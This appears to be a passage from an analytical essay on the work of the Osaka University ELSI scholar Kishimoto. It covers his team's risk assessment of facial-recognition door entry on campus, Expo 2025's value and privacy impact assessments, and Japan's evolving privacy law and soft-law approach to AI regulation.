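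Next, the team traced the data. A user reads the privacy policy on a website, agrees to it and uploads a photograph with proof that they belong to the university. The university's server and NEC's cloud both store the photograph. At the door, the system extracts features from the camera image, compares them with those of the stored photograph and opens the door if the match exceeds a threshold. The university planned to delete the images taken at the door after about two weeks and to use them for nothing else.

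Many people who never upload a photograph also walk past these cameras. Besides students and staff, the team listed children at the campus nursery and their parents, shop workers, contractors, local residents, applicants, foreign visitors, and patients of the university hospitals. Each assessor then wrote down possible risks, stating who would suffer and what they would lose. This produced 57 entries, which the group merged into 13 risks. (The counts in its table add up to 58.)

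| Risk | Entries | Added countermeasures |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting or keeping too much data | 1 | Shorter storage of entry logs |
| Introduction without consultation | 1 | Briefings, website, prior dialogue, contact desk |
| Poor explanation of what the system does | 21 | Briefings, privacy policy, notices at cameras |
| Unclear rules on giving data to public bodies | 2 | Briefings, privacy policy |
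| Difficulty registering, changing or deleting a face | 3 | User manual |
| Weak accountability | 6 | Briefings, contact desk |
| Misidentification | 8 | Notices, card keys |
| Exclusion of people who cannot or will not use it | 6 | English documents, card keys |
| Impersonation | 3 | Identity check at registration, card keys |
| Nuisance, such as pulling faces at the camera | 2 | None |
| No check after launch | 3 | Contact desk |
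| Bystanders in the picture | 1 | None |
| Invalid consent | 1 | Briefings, ban on registration targets |

More than a third of the entries concern poor explanation, including fears that the university was monitoring people or had abolished the cards. The team found this weakness, which Kishimoto also saw at Osaka Station, before the launch.

The assessors scored a reasonable worst case for each risk. Four risks required action, eight needed to be reduced as far as possible, and one could stay as it was. After asking the university's digital transformation office what it had already done, they proposed twelve further measures and scored the risks again, assuming the office would carry out all of them. This second score is the residual risk, meaning what remains after countermeasures. None of the risks still required action, and Kishimoto and colleagues concluded that the system probably carried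 no unacceptable risk, which is how Guide 51 defines safety.

One risk was invalid consent. Staff might register because their department was promoting the system and colleagues expected them to, so clicking the consent button would mean little. The team rated this risk high at first but expected briefings to lower the score sharply. It also proposed forbidding departments to set targets for how many people registered or used the system, which would remove a manager's reason to pressure staff.

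The system may wrongly reject someone, who then misses a class or a meeting, or wrongly admit someone. The team expected card keys and notices at the cameras to lower the risk of misidentification. A card key lets in a student whom the system has rejected, but neither measure stops a stranger whom it mistakes for a professor.

For people who cannot or do not want to use facial recognition, the remedy is again the card, along with English versions of important documents such as the privacy policy. Their risk also ended below the level that required action. However, the team seems to have counted the card twice. It assumed from the start that people could keep using their cards, then listed them as a countermeasure. If the first scores already allowed for the cards, they cannot lower those scores again.

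### How much weight the scores can carry

The assessment came late, after Osaka University had chosen the technology and the supplier. In slides from March 2025, the university's ELSI Center recalls that it first noticed the system through a press release in December 2023. It contacted the digital transformation office and carried out the assessment with about ten people between January and March 2024. Among other measures, the report proposed consulting users beforehand, but it appeared in the month the trial was due to begin. The center could improve the notices and the rules around the cameras, but the decision to have cameras had already been made.

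The team was also not fully independent. Kishimoto and colleagues describe themselves as a third party, and the office that ran the system formally asked them for the assessment. But they worked for the university that was introducing the system, and they used a method developed with NEC, the company that supplied it. The second author, Takanori Tanaka, was on secondment from NEC, which the report discloses on its title page, adding that he had no direct connection with the department supplying the university. The team had expertise in ethics, sociology, economics, engineering and pharmacy, but the report mentions interviews only with the office, not with students, contractors or hospital patients.

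The scores are judgments, and multiplying them obscures a judgment about how to weigh severity against the number of people affected. Irreversible damage to fewer than 1% of people scores 4 (4 × 1), the same as slight discomfort for more than half (1 × 4). Among 10,000 users, the method therefore ranks irreversible damage to 99 people equal to slight discomfort for just over 5,000. Irreversible damage also never requires action if it affects fewer than 1% of people. Requiring a separate decision for any risk with an impact score of 4 would avoid this.

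Another weakness is that none of the twelve measures is aimed at bystanders who appear on camera behind a user, although the notices might at least tell them what the camera is for. Like the passengers at Osaka Station, these bystanders have not agreed to anything. The team presumably thought the risk small because the system has no stored photograph to match with an unregistered visitor's face.

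Kishimoto and colleagues acknowledge that their list includes only the risks the assessors could imagine, that some residual risk remains and that some people are more sensitive than others. They therefore call an evaluation after launch indispensable. The center presented the results at an online briefing, and later meetings with the digital office have let it examine other systems sooner, including the digital student cards. This is probably the most useful result of the exercise, because this assessment started late. Publication also lets outsiders check the reasoning, as with the cards. Neither the meetings nor publication can replace the evaluation after launch, which would show whether the risks fell as predicted.

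### Who has to assess, and when

Osaka University had no legal duty to carry out this assessment. In April 2024, two months before the campus report, Kishimoto (2024) compared countries that do impose such duties in *パーソナルデータ利活用のためのリスクマネジメント（1）* (ELSI NOTE 39). He argues that new uses of personal data keep appearing and do not divide neatly into safe and dangerous, or legal and illegal. Japan's privacy law refers to improper acts as well as illegal ones, so somebody has to judge the gray area. He considers the concept of risk indispensable for this.

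A 2002 law requires American federal agencies to complete a privacy impact assessment (PIA) before they develop or buy a system that handles identifiable personal information. A senior official reviews the PIA, and the agency should publish it where practicable. Canadian agencies must report on their PIA when they ask the Treasury Board to approve a project. In 2018, the European Union extended the duty to companies for data processing likely to create a high risk. In Japan, a comparable duty covers mainly public bodies' files containing the national identification number, and companies and universities have carried out assessments voluntarily. Under the Canadian rule, an office like the one in Osaka would have had to start its assessment before its project was approved.

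The methods also differ. American agencies mostly check a project against a list of principles, while Britain's regulator grades harm and likelihood on three levels each. On the British grid, a serious but remote harm counts as low risk, and so does a minimal harm however likely it is. Osaka's grid is somewhat stricter, since both extremes score 4 and the university is expected to reduce them as far as possible. In ELSI NOTE 39, Kishimoto writes that methods need not be uniform because the objects of assessment vary. By June he and his co-authors wanted practice to lead toward general and standardized methods. The two positions are compatible if the steps are standardized and the risk levels are set locally, but he does not say this explicitly.

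Kishimoto, still director of the ELSI Center, returned to the weaknesses of PIA after Expo 2025, the world's fair held in Osaka from April to October that year. He had sat on its expert committee on data use since 2022. Kishimoto (2025) names two problems in *大阪・関西万博における責任あるデータ利活用の試みとしての“VPIA”* (ELSI NOTE 65, December 2025). First, a thorough PIA becomes as long and difficult as a privacy policy. In an earlier survey he helped to conduct, 70% of people outside the data business did not check privacy policies. Second, a PIA usually takes the benefit of a service for granted, although people accept a moderate risk for a large benefit and see no reason to accept even a small risk without one.

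The second criticism also applies to his own team's work on campus. The first of the ten questions was whether the service needs facial recognition, but the list of 13 risks doesn't include the possibility that the university may not need it. The report gives lost cards and tiresome paperwork as reasons for the system but doesn't estimate how much trouble it would save.

The Expo responded with a "value and privacy impact assessment" (VPIA), in which each operator described the benefits of its service, the data it used, the risks and the countermeasures. Five outside reviewers then rated how well they could understand the description. Visitors could open the results from the screen where they agreed to share their data, so they could rely on the reviewers instead of reading the whole assessment. Of the ten services that passed on personal data linked to a visitor's Expo account, eight underwent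 a VPIA. Visitors left more than 1,000 comments in the first month. Some found the explanations clear and persuasive, while others found them too long to read.

The reviewers' task had narrowed during planning. An early proposal would have let them judge whether an operator's efforts were sufficient. The final scale ran only from "fully understandable" to "partly not understandable", because the organizers did not want the rating to look like a seal of approval. Such a review might have caught the poor explanation at Osaka Station. But a clearly described risk can still be too large, and the Expo left the operator and the visitor to decide whether it was. Students from Osaka University had gone further at a 2022 workshop, asking to see who had judged the use of their data to be safe.

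Benefits also proved hard to predict. In a review that Kishimoto reports, the organizers concluded that they should have counted the possible prevention of season-pass misuse as a benefit of face recognition at the gates. They had overestimated the benefit of payment by face because they did not foresee that staff would struggle to operate it. Some other services carried so little risk that they may not have needed a VPIA. The reviewers discussed repeating the assessment about every two months, which would suit a permanent system better than a six-month fair.

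### Cameras that search a crowd

At a campus door or an Expo gate, the user asks the system to confirm who they are. A camera that searches a crowd for a particular face is harder to justify, because most of the people it scans have no chance to refuse. Kishimoto has followed both uses in surveys of biometric technology, which recognizes people by their bodies. Kishimoto (2020) published *Continued* (ELSI NOTE 3) in the center's first month, and his later ELSI NOTE 25 covers April 2020 to November 2022. He compiled the later note mainly from online news, chose the items himself and warns that it is incomplete. It records events more than it states his views.

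The Japanese entries include the use of face recognition to pay at vending machines and board flights, and a news agency's report that police nationwide had begun comparing security camera images with photographs of people they had arrested. Three bookshops in Tokyo's Shibuya district used face recognition against shoplifting. In the second year they had 44 people on their register, five more than before, and recorded 71 incidents, up from 53. They reported no trouble with customers after the launch. These figures come from the project and do not show whether the cameras reduced theft.

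Kishimoto found that regulators abroad were imposing stronger remedies. The US Federal Trade Commission accused the photo app company Everalbum of misleading users about face recognition and of keeping their pictures after they closed their accounts. Under a settlement finalized in 2021, the company had to delete the pictures and the models and algorithms it had developed with them. A company that expects such an order has a financial reason to assess the risk before it trains a model.

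Japan's regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission (2023), addressed cameras that search crowds in *犯罪予防や安全確保のための顔識別機能付きカメラシステムの利用について*. The document concerns private operators of large spaces such as stations and airports, where getting consent in advance is difficult. It covers cameras used to prevent crime or find missing people, and expressly contrasts them with entry systems whose users consent beforehand. It therefore does not cover Osaka University's doors, and it probably would not cover the crowd experiment at Osaka Station, which was not designed to find specific people. However, the Commission invites others to use the document as a reference.

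Kishimoto and the Commission agree that obeying the privacy law is not enough. The Commission warns that an operator can also infringe people's privacy under general civil law, and that cameras in many places could together trace a person's movements over long periods. It calls a PIA, a trial period, public explanation and checks after launch "desirable", but this means they are voluntary, as the document uses "must" for legal duties. For an unusually novel system, it also suggests a committee of outsiders.

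The Commission wants an operator to begin by stating exactly which crime it hopes to prevent, then examine how serious and urgent the problem is, list the effective means, and choose one that intrudes less on people's rights. A shop, for example, might find that electronic tags on its goods are enough. The campus assessment took the cameras as given and examined how to make them acceptable. The Commission's approach is better for deciding whether to install cameras, while the campus method is more useful afterward because it shows which remaining problem deserves attention first. The Commission provides a checklist but no scale for grading the risks.

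Kishimoto was not on the expert panel behind the document, according to the Commission's roster of ten members. The legal scholar Jōji Shishido chaired the panel. Two members, Hiroaki Kikuchi and Kaori Ishii, had also served on the committee that reviewed the Osaka Station plan in 2014.

PIA has since become one of the tools that the Commission officially recommends, according to JIPDEC (2026), the foundation that runs Japan's privacy certification mark. JIPDEC also notes that risk assessment has been compulsory since 2016 for chemicals in the workplace, the field closest to the one where Kishimoto began.

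## AI rules in Japan and his part in making policy

Kishimoto's case for assessing risks before launch depends partly on a change he sees in Japanese law. In a March 2025 talk, he described Japan's Act on the Protection of Personal Information as originally a set of formal rules, which an outsider can check from visible facts, such as whether a company has told people what it will use their data for. He contrasted this with the European Union's data protection regulation, the GDPR, which emphasizes proportionality. He calls the GDPR's rules substantive because somebody has to weigh the interests and risks in each case.

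He argues that the Japanese law is also becoming substantive, and that it has to. His main evidence is a 2020 amendment that bans businesses from using personal information in ways that could encourage or induce illegal or improper acts. A company that sells lists of elderly people who live alone could break the ban if the buyers are likely to be swindlers, even if it stated its purpose correctly and obtained every consent. Deciding whether it did requires judging how likely the fraud was and whether the company should have foreseen it.

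Courts normally settle the meaning of a word like "improper" case by case, but they rule only after someone has used the data and someone else has objected. The pacing problem therefore applies to courts too, and a developer with a new product has no rulings to consult. Kishimoto concludes that developers need to assess the risks of their own product before launch, take countermeasures, and show that no ethically unacceptable risk remains, which is what he means by social technology.

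Kishimoto's conclusion goes further than the ban. A company can comply with the ban without showing anything to anyone, and a use of data may be ethically unacceptable even if it does not encourage an improper act. An assessment would probably help a company defend itself later, but the ban does not require one. His argument is better as advice on how to act under a vague law than as an account of what the law requires.

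### Consent, and who would check

A few days later, at a public symposium of the Science Council of Japan, Kishimoto applied the argument to data about schoolchildren. Schools often ask for parents' consent as a precaution. That works when the consequences are easy to picture, as when a school wants to post sports day photographs on its website. But a school or town can also combine several kinds of data to predict which child may stop attending or which family may be abusing a child. Parents can hardly imagine all the consequences that might follow from consenting to this, including discrimination against the children the system identifies. Kishimoto added that Japan's privacy law neither defines consent nor sets conditions for it, and has no express provisions on children's data.

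In its March 2024 guidance, the education ministry advises that obeying the privacy law is not enough. It says people should also understand and accept how others use their educational data, and should not suffer a disadvantage from uses they did not want. Kishimoto asks whether a minor can understand and accept these uses, and how anyone is supposed to predict the disadvantage. The ministry also recommends privacy impact assessments, which is close to his own answer.

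His answer would require a company that sells a tool for predicting truancy to find out what happens to children the tool wrongly flags or misses, and whether teachers start to treat flagged children differently. The company would then have to decide which safeguards to add, judge the remaining risk, and explain all this in plain language before the first school signs up. A large supplier can hire people to do this work, but a small one may struggle.

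Kishimoto offers several ideas about who could check the result:

- Companies could make a public pledge, as American school suppliers did on student privacy.
- Public bodies and companies could jointly certify apps and list them in a catalog for schools.
- Boards of education could set up a body to examine each new use of data, much as a university's ethics committee examines research plans.

He presents these as alternatives without ranking them, but they differ a lot in strength. A pledge leaves the company to judge its own conduct. With certification, an outsider examines the app but not how a particular school uses it. One town might use an attendance app only to print registers, while another uses the same app's data to help predict child abuse. A board of education could review the actual use and refuse it, which would give municipalities a safeguard where Kishimoto found none. But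 the board may also be the body that wants the tool, so its reviewers would need some independence from the department buying it.

### Regulation as a condition for new technology

In a chapter on science policy and regulation for the Tokyo Foundation for Policy Research, published in March 2024, Kishimoto argues that the function of regulation has changed. People used to see it as restricting an activity, but for a new technology the activity may be impossible without it. Few companies will invest in drone deliveries while they are unsure what the law allows. He cites Brad Smith of Microsoft, who in 2018 called for a law on facial recognition, which Microsoft was selling. Kishimoto thinks drones and self-driving cars need new rules made for them, and that merely relaxing the old ones will not win public acceptance.

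Detailed rules are a poor fit because they arrive late and may block innovation if a government forces them through. Public pressure after an accident can also make rules too strict. Kishimoto reports that governments are therefore looking for regulation that is proportionate to the risk, specifies outcomes rather than methods, and can change quickly. Such regulation leaves room for soft law, such as voluntary rules, and for rules that companies and regulators write together.

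Much of the chapter describes what others have tried. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, wants governments to replace "regulate and forget" with "adapt and learn". Britain set up a Regulatory Horizons Council in 2020 to look for promising technologies and advise the government on how to regulate them. Its reports range from fusion energy to AI in medical devices. Canada has an outside committee that advises on making regulation more competitive. Kishimoto also mentions the British white paper of March 2023 on a "pro-innovation" approach to AI, but he does not propose that Japan copy it.

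Kishimoto had already surveyed global policy on generative AI with two colleagues. *Overview of Ethical, Legal, and Social Issues (ELSI) in Generative AI* (Kishimoto, Katirai and Ide, 2023) covers April to August 2023. The center published the 67-page survey that September as ELSI NOTE 30, a sequel to the one it had issued in the spring. It predates the European Union's adoption of the AI Act in 2024, so it is now mainly useful as history.

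Kishimoto ends the Tokyo Foundation chapter with his own recommendations on how Japan makes rules of any kind. He first recommends fixing regulatory impact assessment, in which a ministry estimates the effects of a proposed rule before adopting it. Japan introduced this in 2007, later than any other OECD member. Ministries now produce more than 100 assessments a year, but they write them after deciding what the rule will contain and quantify few of the costs or benefits. In most other member countries an independent body can send back a poor assessment, but Japanese ministries review their own, which Kishimoto gives as one reason the quality has stayed low.

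He recommends that the depth of the analysis match the impact of the rule. He also says the government should consider a central body with the authority and skill to judge how large that impact is. For digital technology and AI, he wants assessments to cover fundamental rights and democracy as well as the environment, safety and health.

Kishimoto's criticism of the ministries raises a problem for his advice to companies. If officials do poor work when nobody can send it back, a company that assesses its own product will probably do no better, since it also has money at stake. He suggests a body with authority over the process for ministries, but offers outside certification for companies only as one option among several.

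The second recommendation follows from a flaw in the usual method of assessment, which compares a world with the rule to a world without it. If the government requires sprinklers in hospitals, analysts can compare the cost of installing them with the fire damage they prevent. This comparison does not work for drones, because without a rule there is hardly any drone business to bear the costs. The rule's main effect is to allow that business to exist. Kishimoto therefore wants ministries to consider how rules affect innovation, investment and international competitiveness, and to look for forms of governance that promote them.

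That would correct an omission, but it would also give a ministry that wants to promote an industry a new way to justify a weak rule. The wider list of protected values would make such a rule harder to justify. Kishimoto does not explain how an official should weigh a gain in investment against a loss to democracy.

He also wants the government to count self-regulation and joint regulation as part of "regulation", and to open a single office for products that fall between ministries. His last recommendation is "responsible lobbying". Companies hold most of the current knowledge about new technology, so officials depend on them for information. If officials consult companies in private, the regulator may come to serve the industry, which economists call regulatory capture. Kishimoto accepts that trade secrets prevent full disclosure in real time, but he wants both sides to keep records and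 be as open as they can. This matters especially for soft law, since companies often help write the guidelines they later follow.

Kishimoto doesn't always mean a kind of law when he recommends a "risk-based approach". In a short, undated statement for a JST discussion of genome synthesis, he called the approach an important way to close gaps in how institutions handle the ELSI of data use, now that the line between medical and other uses is blurring. He wanted to use experience from other fields to set up risk assessment, management and communication in advance. An institution could do this under binding law, under guidelines or with no rule at all.

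### The AI Act and its guidelines

Japan's AI Act, passed in May 2025, relies mainly on soft law. Dai-ichi Life Research Institute (2026) describes it as a basic law without penalties that emphasizes promoting the use of AI. One Asia Lawyers Group (2026) reports in its newsletter *日本の AI 法制* that the Act came fully into force on September 1, 2025, and that only one of its 28 articles is effectively addressed to companies.

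Two sets of guidelines supply most of the detail. The government's AI Strategic Headquarters issued the first set under the Act on December 19, 2025, and Clifford Chance (2026), another law firm, describes it as voluntary and risk-based. The second set is for businesses, and its latest version, 1.2, dates from March 31, 2026. One Asia Lawyers Group warns companies that the lack of binding rules does not mean they can do nothing, because the guidelines shape what people expect of them in practice. The group also notes in its newsletter that the second AI Basic Plan, which the cabinet approved on July 14, 2026, calls for "active and continual review" of the system, including the Act itself.

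Japan had used soft law for AI long before this. *AI セーフティ ファクトシート 2025* (2026), from the government's AI Safety Institute, begins its list of national principles and strategies with the 2019 Social Principles of Human-Centric AI.

In March 2025, when the Act was still a bill, Kishimoto quoted one of its basic principles at the Science Council symposium. The principle concerns AI research and use for improper purposes or by inappropriate methods, and it calls for transparency and other measures to keep research and use proper. He saw in it the same turn toward substantive rules as in the privacy law. He then asked how anyone could judge what is appropriate when the technology keeps changing, and whether revising guidelines one after another would be fast enough.

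The government has since chosen to keep revising, and it is too early to tell whether that will be enough. Kishimoto's question is also harder to answer under the AI Act than under the privacy law. Courts can eventually define "improper" under the privacy law, but they will have few occasions to interpret "inappropriate" under the AI Act because it has no penalties. People who suffer harm can still sue under other laws. If rulings never accumulate, developers will have more need to judge for themselves, as Kishimoto says, but less to fear if they judge carelessly or not at all.

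Investors might supply some of the missing pressure on companies to be transparent about AI. Kudo, Jitsuzumi and Ema (2026), in *透明性を起点としたAIの適正性確保に向けた提言*, distinguish laws that compel this transparency from incentives that reward it. They expect little legal harmony soon because major countries disagree about regulation, and they see more flexibility in incentives. They note that shareholder proposals on AI transparency have increased since 2023, and want the government to encourage companies to publish voluntary transparency reports that investors can read.

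Fumiko Kudo works at Kishimoto's center, but Kishimoto did not write the proposal. It is not evidence of his view, though it fits his idea that a company should show its work to others. Investors who read a transparency report depend on what the company chose to include, and they may care more about a scandal that lowers the share price than about a harm nobody notices.

### The case for a statutory framework

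Fumio Shinpo, a legal scholar who has written on the European AI Act, argues that voluntary rules need a statutory framework. *AI 規正論 2.0*, another proposal for a new system of AI regulation, relies on conformity assessment and integrated certification. Conformity assessment means checking a product against set requirements, often before it goes on sale. For risky products, an outside body often does the checking. The title replaces the usual word for regulation with one that sounds the same but means putting something right.

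Kishimoto agrees with part of this. He wants evidence of safety before launch, includes third-party certification among his options, and thinks new technologies need rules of their own. He has also observed that discussions of AI regulation often refer to the model for drugs and medical devices, where the maker needs official approval. But he starts with the developer's own assessment. In his Tokyo Foundation chapter and his two talks of March 2025, he takes no position on the central question of whether a law should require companies to assess AI systems, and he does not say what should happen to a company that refuses.

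Kishimoto's account of the ministries supports Shinpo's side, since it shows what happens to self-assessment when no one can reject it, but the European experience supports caution. *AI 規正論 2.0* reports that the later stages of the EU's AI Act were facing delay because the technical standards were late, the certifying bodies were not ready and the EU wanted to simplify its rules. The EU has since postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026 in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force". Certifiers need standards to check against, and standards writers have the same trouble keeping up with AI as lawmakers do.

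A law could require an assessment and its publication without fixing the method or the acceptable level of risk, roughly as American law does for federal agencies that handle personal data. This compromise would suit much of what Kishimoto says. Developers would keep the flexibility he wants, but companies could no longer skip the assessment. Companies could still publish flattering assessments, so an outside body would have to be able to challenge them.

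### His place in government and advisory bodies

Kishimoto's clearest official role is in radiation, not AI. He was a member of the Radiation Council, which examines Japan's technical standards for protecting people from radiation, a subject close to his work on reference values. One undated roster lists him as director of the ELSI Center, so it dates from April 2020 or later. Another gives only his professorship at Osaka University. The rosters don't show what he argued in the meetings or how far he influenced any standard.

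He was also an associate member of the Science Council of Japan, which represents the country's scientists, when he spoke at its symposium in March 2025. In his talk, he acknowledged a JST-funded project on the ELSI of educational technology, led by Kei Kano of Shiga University and due to run from October 2022 to March 2026. The Tokyo Foundation, a private think tank, listed him as a research director in 2024. He also belongs to HAICU, a group on AI within the international U7+ alliance of universities, according to the ELSI Center's *年次報告書 2023* (2024).

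Kishimoto's influence on AI policy seems to come mostly through talks and reports, such as the ELSI Center's survey of issues in generative AI. The center published the survey a few weeks before the AI Strategy Council set out the government's early questions about generative AI in *AI に関する暫定的な論点整理* (2023), released in May. He was not on the council at the time. Its eight members included the chair, the engineer Yutaka Matsuo, and Arisa Ema, who later wrote the transparency proposal with Kudo. Kishimoto has been closer to the drafting at his own university, where the center helped write the guidelines on generative AI for students and staff in 2023.
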